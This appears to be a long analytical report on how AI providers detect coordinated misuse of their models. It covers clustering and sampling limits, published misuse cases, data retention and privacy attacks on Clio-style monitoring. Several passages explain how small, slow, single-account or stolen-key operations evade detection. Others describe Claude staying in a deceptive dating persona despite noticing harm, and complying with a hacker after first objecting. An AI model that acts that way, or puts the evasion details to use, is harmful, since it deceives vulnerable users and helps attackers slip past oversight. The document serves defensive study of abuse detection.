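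The bigger problem in detecting coordinated abuse is that both numbers come from judging conversations one at a time. A cluster of keyword requests would have a low concern score and a low flag rate, so the two methods would agree and nobody would have a reason to look at it. The chart that Tamkin and colleagues published omits clusters with concern scores below 1.75 for readability, and the keyword network would probably have been among them. The comparison is a good way to improve classifiers, but someone looking for networks also has to examine the harmless-looking clusters.

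### How many conversations an operation needs

Clustering can reveal an operation only if enough of its conversations are in the sample. Suppose a provider samples 1% of its conversations and, as in the example from *CLIOPATRA*, hides every cluster with fewer than 50. If an operation has n conversations, the sample will contain on average

n × 0.01

of them. An operation with 500 conversations will therefore contribute about five, far below the minimum. To contribute 50 on average, it needs 50 ÷ 0.01 = 5,000 conversations.

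Even 5,000 isn't reliably enough, because a random sample will sometimes contain fewer than the average. The table gives the probability of reaching the minimum if the provider samples each conversation independently and the operation has a cluster to itself.

| Conversations in the operation | Average number in the sample | Chance of at least 50 in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | Practically zero |
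| 4,000 | 40 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 52% |
| 6,000 | 60 | 92% |
| 7,000 | 70 | More than 99% |

Clustering can only detect conversations from the sampling period, and the 2024 analyses each covered one to three weeks. If an operation spreads 5,000 conversations evenly over 50 weeks, a two-week period will include only 200 of them, and a 1% sample of that period will contain about two. An operation that works slowly can therefore produce a lot of material without being detected.

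The Bangladeshi fake-news operation used software to request batches of 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts from Claude. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches. If each batch was a separate conversation, a 1% sample would contain about one of them. The research version of Clio wouldn't have included any, because the software used the API, which that version excludes.

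A small operation is unlikely to form its own cluster. If five of an operation's 500 conversations are sampled, they will probably join a larger cluster on a similar subject. If that cluster has 100 conversations, the 50 summaries that the naming model reads will include an average of two or three from the operation, which is unlikely to affect the cluster's name.

Anthropic uses much the same reasoning to argue that outsiders can't easily manipulate its published studies. Anyone who planted conversations to create a false pattern would need them to be picked in random sampling and to cluster tightly enough to meet the minimums. Anthropic considers this possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It is probably right, but a small operation that isn't trying to be noticed would have to meet the same conditions before a reviewer could see it.

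### The minimum number of accounts

A minimum number of accounts can hide an operation even if it has many conversations. Suppose the provider also hides clusters with fewer than ten accounts. One account with 100,000 conversations would contribute about 1,000 to a 1% sample, or 20 times the minimum number of conversations, but if those conversations formed their own cluster, the provider would still hide it.

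This would affect many serious cases. The Kenyan tweets came from one account. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, and in five of them Anthropic described removing a single account. One of those five, the Central African radio operation, had the highest reach rating in the report. Two other operations used three and four accounts, so at least seven of the nine would have fallen short of ten accounts, however much they produced.

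### What changes without the minimums

Anthropic's safety runs don't use either minimum, so a cluster from one account can appear. This may have mattered in the resale case, which involved only "several" accounts. But removing the minimums doesn't put more of an operation's conversations in the sample. The operation with 500 conversations still contributes about five, and those can end up in a cluster of innocent conversations.

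The provider could sample more. If it handles ten million short conversations a week, clustering all of them instead of 1% would raise the cost from about $49 to about $4,900 at the 2024 prices, which a large company could easily afford. That would include all 500 of the operation's conversations, enough to fill five clusters of average size.

The difficulty is reviewing the results. With about 100 conversations per cluster, the 1% run would produce 1,000 clusters and the full run 100,000. Reading the full run's cluster names at five seconds each would take almost 140 hours. Sorting the clusters by concern score would help with openly harmful requests but would put the keyword network near the bottom of the list. Sorting by a cluster's growth rate or its number of conversations per account would suit coordinated abuse better.

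Clustering only conversations about one subject, as Anthropic did before the elections, would keep the number of clusters manageable. But it works better for finding harms that staff already suspect than ones they haven't thought of.

Tamkin and colleagues warned that Clio is no use for rare events such as a single extreme misuse. When it runs on a small sample, it can also miss much larger operations. With a 1% sample, Clio would probably miss an operation with 500 conversations, even though that is a sustained effort that could harm a lot of people.

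They also wrote that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent, because the system makes mistakes and people may try to evade it. Sampling alone would also prevent such proof. The chance that a 1% sample contains none of an operation's n conversations is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for 300 conversations and 37% for 100. If a reviewer read every sampled conversation, could recognise every harmful one and found none, they could be fairly confident that no operation had 300 or more conversations in that period, but they couldn't rule out one with 100.

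## Misuse that both methods can miss

An operation can fill whole clusters and still look innocent because the harmful part happens where the provider can't see it. Sometimes the provider has no conversations to examine, or has them under the wrong customer's name.

### Harm outside the conversation

In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was using Claude to pose as most of the people on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, about 2.36 million messages and at least 25,000 people who had talked to them. Users paid to keep matching and chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real gig workers, who made the video calls and social media follows that Claude couldn't.

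The size limits of clustering were not an obstacle here. But a cluster of these chats would probably have been titled as romantic role-play, which many people enjoy while knowing that their partner is an AI. The studio's instructions to Claude also read like those of an ordinary companion app. Even an honest app might tell Claude never to admit to being automated, to keep up the fiction. The deception was in the advertising, which wasn't part of the chats, so an analyst reading a few of them could easily have missed it too.

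In a small number of sampled conversations, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Searching Claude's reasoning for mentions of harm might have produced a lead.

Anthropic didn't explain what led it to the studio. It may have noticed the accounts, most of which came from reseller networks that it already tries to detect. It may also have noticed the programming work, because the studio used Claude to build the apps as well. Anthropic cites developer documents about hiding features from app store reviewers, and anyone reading those would have understood the business much faster than someone reading the chats.

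In one case, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find suppliers, ask for quotes and draft tender documents. The goods included German instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrews. Anthropic concluded that the user was buying for Russian government and defence customers, though it couldn't confirm this for every order. It described the requests as "individually mundane", and clustering by topic would have grouped them with requests from ordinary purchasing departments.

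However, the user also had Claude write briefings to a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. An analyst who opened the account could have found this evidence among a great many price lists, but no analyst could check where the goods ended up. The user claimed that the magnetic instruments were for civilian biomedical work.

### Conversations that nobody stored

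Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention. Its staff can therefore learn that a request triggered an alert, but not what the user worked on over the previous month.

In May 2026, one of these classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more dangerous. It could also have helped to develop vaccines, and Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm. Anthropic investigated further even though the block had worked, because the scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute.

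It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform used a zero-retention service, which hid what the scientists were asking. Anthropic wrote that the blocked request would normally have gone through this platform, so it may have learned of the platform only because one request took a different route. The developers had also used Claude through accounts without zero retention, where they discussed the scientists as customers. A more careful platform might have left neither trace, and nobody knows how many such platforms exist.

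Anthropic later searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is a sensible way to look for a known problem, but it can't cover conversations that nobody stored.

### Accounts that point to the wrong person

When a hacker uses stolen API keys, the conversations appear under the customer's name. The political hacker who worked entirely on stolen keys sent requests that were mixed in with the owners' own, so even the account history was misleading. According to Anthropic, the hacker targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. The hacker also combined stolen records into a website where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

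An analyst who sees a software company's account asking about security flaws may reasonably assume that the company is testing its own products, even if a hacker is using its stolen key. Clustering doesn't solve this, because one hacker with several stolen keys looks like several unrelated customers. The best remaining signal is a change in behaviour, such as a company that has only used Claude for customer service starting to scan other companies' websites. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also says that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. If the key's owner has zero retention, there is no past traffic to compare new activity with.

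The owner may notice first, because the owner gets the bill. In one case, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks.

When a reseller's customers share an account, many people look like one user. Anthropic found an account that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used it to draft an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The research focused on weakening a virus, so the classifiers did not block this work, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

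Anthropic's investigators usually judge a request by its context, but most of the context in this reseller's account came from other, unrelated customers. Aggregate analysis that requires a minimum number of accounts would also have counted all of these customers as one user. The login records were more useful than the conversations because they linked the reseller to a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

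Some people behind the requests don't know they are using Claude. Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage to track a single person and thought it was using Moonshot's Kimi model. Anthropic could attribute the accounts to Moonshot, but that alone would not have identified the customer conducting the surveillance.

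### Work done elsewhere

A provider can't see what users do with other companies' models, and OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat activity is not always limited to one model. The dating-app studio used a second company's model to suggest replies for its gig workers to send, and an image model to make profile pictures. The image model's provider might have seen only a customer making a lot of portraits.

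People can also do the work themselves instead of using AI. A search for AI-generated text would have missed much of what the Russian research centre in Latin America published, because its unwitting local staff wrote it.

When a model refuses a request, users often try another. The platform for life scientists sent a competitor requests that Claude would refuse. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals spent several weeks working with Claude's older and weaker models, because the classifiers on newer ones blocked the subject. Anthropic considers this case a partial success, since the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. Because users can switch models, a fall in harmful requests to one model is poor evidence that fewer people are attempting misuse.

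A surveillance system in Mali was even harder to follow. A consultant who probably lived in Bamako and worked with the state intelligence service used a single Claude subscription to design and program it. The system, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It can write an intelligence dossier on any phone number and, at the consultant's request, does not require a warrant to do so. Because a model on the system's own computers writes the dossiers, Anthropic could see someone building the software but not whom the intelligence service used it against.

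### What a ban can't stop

Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the design, but Lakana 360 kept running. By the time Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets, the group had already built simulation tools that work offline. A ban disrupts a propaganda operation that needs new posts every day, even if only for a few weeks, but it has much less effect on someone who has already finished their software. Early detection therefore matters more for this kind of misuse.

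Operators can also return after a ban. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life sciences platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that connected it to Claude, but the platform regained access within days. Within weeks, its developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The chikungunya research had also continued, and Claude was helping to edit the results.

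Larger organisations may have replacement accounts ready. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, which was using them to copy Claude's abilities, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how much misuse a provider has disrupted. Even a long pause is weak evidence that a ban worked unless the provider could detect the activity if it resumed. The operator may have given up, but may also have switched to a local model or begun reaching the provider's model through a customer whose conversations nobody keeps.

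### Operations that outsiders found first

In February 2026, the Israeli security company Gambit Security reported that someone had used Claude to attack the Mexican government's networks and steal data. According to its findings, quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the hacker wrote to Claude in Spanish and told it to act as an elite hacker. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts.

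The hacker had also tried OpenAI's models. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), OpenAI had identified these attempts, and its models had refused to help. OpenAI also banned the accounts and thanked Gambit for getting in touch. Its statement doesn't make clear whether the company noticed the attempts before or after Gambit contacted it, which matters a great deal for judging how well it detects misuse.

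Anthropic's response also doesn't make clear whether an alert had reached anyone before Gambit did. Anthropic did not include the case in its September 2026 report, although an attack on a national government seems notable enough. The Mexican government may have noticed something earlier. heise online's *Claude* noted that the government had announced in December that it was investigating a possible breach of public databases, but it isn't clear whether this was the same attack.

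Outsiders also brought the Central African radio operation to light. As in the Mexican case, Claude had objected to something the user wanted, and the user had carried on. The provider had a signal in both cases but probably failed to follow it up. Investigating every objection would waste a lot of time, because Claude also objects to many harmless requests. An objection followed by help with the same task should be rarer, and a provider could extract it as a facet or use it as a lead.

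Other outside discoveries, such as the Poipet scam network and the North Korean remote workers, are harder to assess because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what its own systems had already detected.

Outsiders can also know about an organisation long before it uses a particular model. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described the surveillance products of a company called S2T. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a similar system, either for S2T or as part of it. As the provider, only Anthropic could see the new system being built. Anthropic caught the system at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets. Published investigations like the one by Forbidden Stories are an easy source of names and techniques to search for.

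### Keeping conversations for longer

The most direct way to prevent missing data is to keep the conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule, effective 9 June 2026, that conversations with Fable and similar models be kept for 30 days, even for customers who otherwise had zero retention. Staff could not read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in cases such as an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access.

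Businesses disliked the rule, especially those with legal duties to protect their clients' information. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quoted Anthropic's prediction that the policy would be unpopular and its concern about losing business if competitors didn't follow. Competitors didn't follow, and on 19 August OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep zero retention and announced a new form of automated monitoring. Two weeks later, Anthropic was backing away from its requirement, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

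The rule would not have helped much with the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, because it covered only models of the Mythos class, such as Fable, and nearly all of those cases involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic had good reason to start with the models that could do the most harm, but people who want to avoid monitoring can choose an older model.

Both companies now offer a compromise in which software looks for patterns across a customer's conversations without letting the provider's staff read them.

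| | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can control storage | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI with encryption keys that the customer controls |
| Who receives alerts | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only the category and severity |
| Can the provider's staff read flagged conversations? | No | Only if the customer shares them |

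Anthropic's version entered public beta in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the alerts contain no prompts or answers and that customers pay for the storage. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention, so for some weeks it had neither stored conversations nor the new monitoring for those customers.

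This arrangement should work well for stolen keys, because the customer is a victim and wants to know, but it works badly if the customer is misusing the model. The life sciences platform would have received alerts about its own users and could have ignored them, or used them to learn what the monitoring detects.

OpenAI can at least act on an alert's category and severity, but these wouldn't have revealed that a military institute was going to host the chikungunya research, which was one of the main reasons Anthropic investigated. OpenAI will also have to decide some bans without seeing the evidence, and a wrongly banned customer may have to share confidential conversations to appeal. As a fallback, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

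Software that examines each customer separately could also miss a hacker who uses keys from ten companies, because the hacker might do too little with each key to trigger an alert. Pooling limited signals from all ten companies could reveal the hacker, but it would share slightly more about each customer with the provider.

### Checking who users are

Anthropic can require an account's owner to verify their identity if there are signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes it more expensive to replace thousands of banned accounts, but it doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key, whose real owner may already have passed every check. One criminal group that Anthropic investigated tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other services and then took over the verified sessions, so a verified account doesn't always belong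 to the person using it.

Each false alarm also means asking an innocent person for identity documents. Someone who uses a VPN for privacy may look like someone hiding their country. Checking only suspicious accounts reduces the number of innocent people asked, and a provider could show how often this happens by publishing how many people it asks and how many turn out to be legitimate.

Trusted-access programmes go further and reserve certain abilities for users the provider has approved. Anthropic argues that they are "the only safe way" to offer advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably distinguish someone developing a medicine from someone developing a poison. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers redesigned toxins largely without interference from the classifiers, which it had built to stop novices from making known weapons.

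There are strong arguments against relying on classifiers alone, but approving users has limits too. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and most would probably have passed a simple check of their qualifications. Some may not have known what their research was for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A provider would therefore have to judge institutions as well as people, which would exclude some honest scientists because of where they work. Criminals have also started to target the companies and programmes with access to restricted models.

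### Sharing findings between companies

Sharing information between companies is the only one of these remedies that directly addresses operations spread over several models. After the dating-app case, Anthropic gave details of the operation to the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and to Apple and Google, which run the app stores. Each company could then recognise activity that had looked harmless on its own service. Sharing takes staff time, because a company that receives a tip still has to investigate, and it can't help when the operator runs a model on their own computer.

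Sharing can also spread mistakes. If a provider passes on the name attached to a stolen key, other companies may ban the victim. A reseller's account may contain the conversations of a dozen unrelated people. The operation's network addresses and software traces are usually safer to share than customers' names. A provider that shares a name should state how it ruled out a stolen key or a reseller.

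## Protecting users' privacy while looking for abuse

Both methods require a provider to examine conversations that users expected to be private. Which is more intrusive depends partly on how much private information appears in the cluster descriptions that staff see.

### Reading a few people closely or processing everyone

Analyst investigations leave almost all users alone, because an investigator needs a lead before opening an account. But an investigator who opens one can see a lot. In the romance scam, OpenAI's staff could also read the scammers' records of the men they were defrauding, who may never have used ChatGPT. Leads are often wrong, too, as in the blender example, so investigators will read some innocent people's conversations.

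Analysts also depend on mass processing, because many of their leads come from safety classifiers that score ordinary users' messages. A provider that gave up aggregate analysis to protect privacy would still be running software over nearly every message.

The case for aggregate analysis depends on people seeing little of users' conversations. Tamkin and colleagues pointed out that reading conversations can also expose reviewers to distressing material. Clio doesn't support analysis by location, which makes it harder to single out a community but also harder to look for operations in one country.

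Tamkin and colleagues accepted that some users might find the system invasive, and that it could reveal sensitive information about a community without identifying any member. Outside experts they consulted raised the question of government access. That worry seems most serious for the safety version, which can link results to accounts. A government trying to find out who had asked about a banned protest would learn very little from cluster names, but it could get a list of accounts from the safety version.

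The research version seems less intrusive than having an analyst follow a weak lead, provided that its descriptions don't identify people. The safety version is harder to defend as less intrusive because it is meant to lead staff to particular accounts.

### How much leaks into the descriptions

Anthropic's main evidence that its analysis protects privacy is a test on 5,000 conversations, which found no private information in the cluster descriptions. The pass mark was fairly lenient, since a text could pass even if it narrowed its subject down to a few thousand people. For example, a request for help inviting family to Springfield, Ohio, could pass.

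The sample was also too small to show that leaks are very rare. At about 100 conversations per cluster, 5,000 conversations would form only about 50 clusters. If 6% of all cluster descriptions leaked private information, a check of 50 would find no leaks about one time in 20. The test also didn't include deliberate attempts to make Clio leak.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, January 2026) tested a simpler system on 3,000 synthetic conversations covering 24 topics. Each conversation had a 60% chance of containing a "canary", a unique string such as a made-up email address or phone number. The system clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Canaries appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

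A system that quotes its users will leak. Clio's models are told to summarise and to leave out names, so the result matters mostly to people building cruder tools. Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and had software delete anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary, and no canaries got through.

The deletion probably prevented most of the leaks, since withholding small clusters removed only 20 of the 52 and would have left at least 30 that leaked. The deletion was bound to catch the canaries because the software had a pattern for them, but many real secrets don't come in a known format. The minimum size had a drawback, as it cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

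*CLIOPATRA*, a March 2026 paper since accepted by the machine learning conference NeurIPS, is a much harder test because it involves an attacker. Researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside and Google built a local copy of Clio. They gave it 1,000 real chats from WildChat and one synthetic chat that described a patient's age, gender, symptoms and illness. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, had a list of possible illnesses, and tried to work out which one the patient had. The attacker could add chats and read the finished cluster descriptions, but couldn't see anyone else's conversations. The researchers repeated this for 100 synthetic patients.

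The attacker wanted the patient's chat to be placed in a cluster that otherwise contained only planted chats. An aggregation threshold offers little protection against this, because planted chats count towards the minimum too.

Clio was most vulnerable when the researchers ran it on Alibaba's Qwen models. The attacker gave a confident answer for 65% of patients, and 98% of those answers were right. A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of patients. With Claude models, which Anthropic uses, the attacker gave a confident answer for only 17% of patients, though all of those answers were right.

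The attack also worked less often in larger runs. The table shows the results with Claude models when the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one.

| Genuine chats in the run | Patients whose illness the attacker confidently recovered |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

The last row represents two patients. The researchers still consider this a serious breach, since privacy protection is supposed to work for everyone. But the risk to any particular user is smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers always included the patient's chat in the run. If a provider samples 1% of conversations, a given chat has only a 1% chance of being included. If attacks on included chats succeed 2% of the time, the overall risk is about one in 5,000.

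The most worrying result is that the privacy auditor, the model that should remove revealing descriptions, flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had recovered an illness. It gave more than half of them the top score because they contained no names and because age and gender are common information. It did not account for what a reader may already know about the patient. The result also weakens the evidence from Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, which relied on a similar auditor.

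The problem also occurs outside medicine. In another test with Claude models, the attacker recovered secret API keys from 56 of 100 chats about building an app. The users in those chats asked for the key to appear unaltered, which probably made the attack easier.

### Anthropic's response and the August 2026 audit

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic before publishing. By their account, Anthropic replied promptly, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and acknowledged the overall risk. Anthropic was also considering better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt that these measures will be enough without a formal guarantee.

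In August 2026, Anthropic published the cluster descriptions from its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Before the release, privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone from the descriptions, but they identified nobody.

Anthropic had told the specialists that any of three results would count as a failure: linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person or small group, or exposing an organisation's private plans. It assumed that the attacker would be an outsider working only from published material. It judged that planting conversations would be impractical, partly because Anthropic reveals the sampling period only after a study. An attacker would not know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking.

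*CLIOPATRA* argues that this attacker is too weak. People who take part in a study know its questions in advance, and their acquaintances may too. Anthropic considered dishonest researchers and planted conversations separately, but not a researcher who plants conversations. For example, in METR's study, Anthropic chose a sampling period that straddled the release of a new Claude model, so anyone who knew the plan could have guessed roughly when to plant conversations. There is no sign that anyone did so.

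Staff who check the descriptions may also fail to notice the leak. *CLIOPATRA* includes a version of the attack that makes the leaked descriptions look innocuous. With Claude models, this version worked almost as often as the original, but only about 15% of the descriptions still contained obvious personal details.

The objection is good. The audit is decent evidence that an ordinary outsider can't identify people from the published files, but it didn't test a run that someone had tampered with. Anthropic could test that case by creating accounts with invented secrets and letting the specialists plant conversations in live traffic before a real run.

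### A guarantee that doesn't depend on a model's judgement

Differential privacy, the guarantee behind Google's Urania, has a precise definition. Take two sets of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra conversation. A system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

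A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is the small allowance for failure.

Suppose a cluster has 20 conversations, or 21 if Anna's is among them. Before publishing the count, Urania adds a random whole number, which may be negative. With ε = 1, that number is 0 about 46% of the time and 1 about 17% of the time. A published count of 21 therefore has a 46% probability if Anna's conversation is included and a 17% probability if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is e¹, or about 2.7, which is the largest the definition allows. A reader who started with even odds that Anna was included can now be at most 73% sure that she was. With ε = 0.04, the limit would be 51%.

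The limit has to hold for every possible set of conversations, including one in which an attacker wrote every conversation except Anna's. Tucker-Ray and colleagues therefore say that Urania protects against prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that a model will read.

The protection this gives depends on ε. *CLIOPATRA* also includes an attack on Urania. With ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Neither setting provides a strong formal guarantee, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion, but even at ε = 25 the noise was a much better defence than Clio's auditor. Peter Kairouz, one of the researchers, also helped to create Urania, although the results at ε = 50 were unfavourable to it.

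The guarantee also protects single conversations rather than whole users. If Anna had ten conversations, the limit for all of them together would be e^(10ε). With ε = 1, that is about 22,000, compared with 2.7 for one conversation. Liu and colleagues describe protecting whole users as an open problem.

### Why noise hides small operations

Differential privacy limits the influence of any small set of conversations, and a small operation is exactly that. If an operation has n conversations and δ is 0, then

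Pr[alarm with the operation] ≤ e^(nε) × Pr[alarm without it]

With ε at 0.04, the highest value Tucker-Ray and colleagues allowed, the operation's 20 conversations can multiply the probability of an alarm by at most e^0.8, or about 2.2, however good the clustering algorithm is. If staff accept a false alarm in 1% of runs, they can catch the operation in at most 2.2% of runs. They could catch it 90% of the time only if it had at least 113 conversations, and probably many more, because the formula describes the best case.

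A larger ε relaxes that limit, but the noise in Urania's keyword counts still affects small clusters. Suppose all 20 conversations in a cluster share the keyword "reviews". At the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, about two irrelevant keywords from a list of 200 would also reach a count of 20 through noise alone. The model writing the description has no way to separate these from keywords that came from the conversations. In a cluster of 500 conversations, the same noise would hardly matter.

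New words are even less likely to show up. Some versions of Urania build the keyword list from the conversations, and a word must appear often enough to get onto it. With ε = 1, five keywords per conversation and δ = 1/100,000, Urania's formula gives a threshold of 55. A brand name that a scammer invented and used in 20 conversations would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of getting onto the list.

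In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. Urania put the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", while the version without privacy protection put it under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Yet when they had a language model compare such descriptions, it chose the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. An automated quality check might therefore not show a provider what information it was losing.

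*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google method that does better when analysts know what they want to ask. The analysts write their questions first, and SHIP produces a synthetic table with statistics similar to those of the real conversations. In tests on WildChat, answers based on SHIP's output were right 53% to 63% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% for Urania's, though Urania was designed for open-ended exploration rather than such questions.

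Chen and colleagues acknowledge that private methods can miss rare categories. To compensate, SHIP has a model suggest likely categories from its general knowledge. This could restore a familiar type of fraud to the list, but the model is much less likely to suggest a new one. SHIP also failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation, even when each topic was common. This is a serious weakness for detecting abuse, because an unusual combination of ordinary tasks often reveals an operation.

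Formal privacy guarantees work well for results that a provider publishes. To find small operations, the provider will need a less private search and strict rules about who may use it.

### Who may open a conversation, and when

Anthropic tells users that its research analysis gives employees no access to raw conversations and never examines a specific individual. In a notice to participants in an interview study, Anthropic adds that its Trust and Safety team may review any conversation flagged for violating its usage policy.

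A cluster's name is usually weak grounds for reading users' conversations, because the names tend to exaggerate harm. A sensible rule would require a second sign of abuse, such as many accounts created in the same week or sharing a payment card, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait for one. The reviewer would record the reason, read a few conversations and stop if they were harmless.

If a fifth of the conversations in a cluster are abusive, a reviewer who opens five at random will miss the abuse about a third of the time. Starting with accounts that appear to be connected should find more abuse and expose fewer innocent people. Someone outside the team should check the access log, because an employee could use the review tools to look up an ex-partner.

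### How long to keep data, and what the law requires

Keeping conversations longer helps investigators, but it also exposes more of them to theft or court orders. With a 30-day retention limit, investigators could examine only about 430 conversations at any time from an operation that spread 5,000 evenly over 50 weeks.

A provider could delete the conversations and keep only the summaries, but summaries can be sensitive too. In the *CLIOPATRA* tests, Claude's summaries still revealed the illness of 49% of the patients, so summaries also need a deletion date. Indicators from confirmed operations are more suitable for long storage, if investigators first remove those belonging to people whose keys were stolen.

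The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Companies must limit the processing to stated purposes and keep the data no longer than those purposes require. Stricter rules apply to health data and some other sensitive information. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. These may include some account bans, which is another reason to have a person review them.

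Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, so providers have a strong incentive to call their clusters anonymous. For its pilot, Anthropic used three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. It also adopted the UK regulator's idea of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. A description that let an attacker work out a patient's illness would fail the inference criterion.

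The results of safety runs can't be anonymous, because staff must be able to trace them to accounts. Producing anonymous results still requires software to process personal conversations, so a provider needs a legal basis for both kinds of run. It should also be ready to explain to a regulator why a less intrusive search would not have been enough.

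## Estimating how common a pattern of misuse is

A provider that searches private conversations for some kind of misuse should have an idea of how common it is. The provider can't estimate this from threat reports, because companies choose notable cases for them. Calculating a rate requires counting the misuse and dividing by a total, and the choice of total can change the result enormously.

### Four rates for the same misuse

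A hypothetical provider has one million active accounts and 20 million conversations in a month. Users of 500 accounts get help with phishing emails in 2,000 of those conversations, and the provider catches 200 of those accounts. Across all kinds of misuse, it catches 4,000 of the 20,000 accounts that misused the model.

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate of phishing |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 500 of 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
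| All conversations | 2,000 of 20,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Accounts caught for any misuse | 200 of 4,000 | 5% |
| All accounts that misused the model | 500 of 20,000 | 2.5% |

The 5% is the easiest to calculate, because the provider knows both numbers. But it is twice phishing's true share of misuse, because this provider catches 40% of phishers and only 20% of abusers overall. Anyone who used the 5% to divide a budget between types of misuse would spend too much on phishing.

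The other three rates require an estimate of the misuse that nobody caught. Reviewers can estimate this by checking a random sample of conversations that the classifiers did not flag. Say the classifiers flag 10,000 of 10 million conversations. Reviewers check 500 of these and judge 300 harmful, which suggests about 6,000 harmful conversations among those flagged. They also check 20,000 of the unflagged conversations and find four harmful ones, which suggests about 2,000 more. The total is about 8,000, or 0.08% of all conversations, and the classifiers' recall is about 75%.

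An estimate based on four conversations is imprecise. Allowing for sampling error, the classifiers could have missed anywhere from about 550 to 5,100 harmful conversations, so their recall could be anywhere from 54% to 92%. Reading 20,000 mostly innocent conversations is also a considerable intrusion, so a provider would probably have a model do most of the reading. The method also works only for misuse that a reviewer can recognise in a single conversation, so it would miss the fake blender reviews.

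### What 832 banned accounts were doing

The most detailed public figures on AI-assisted hacking come from Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber abuse over a year and could describe in enough detail. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summaries, and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue divides attacks into tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

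| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising code or files | 64.7% |
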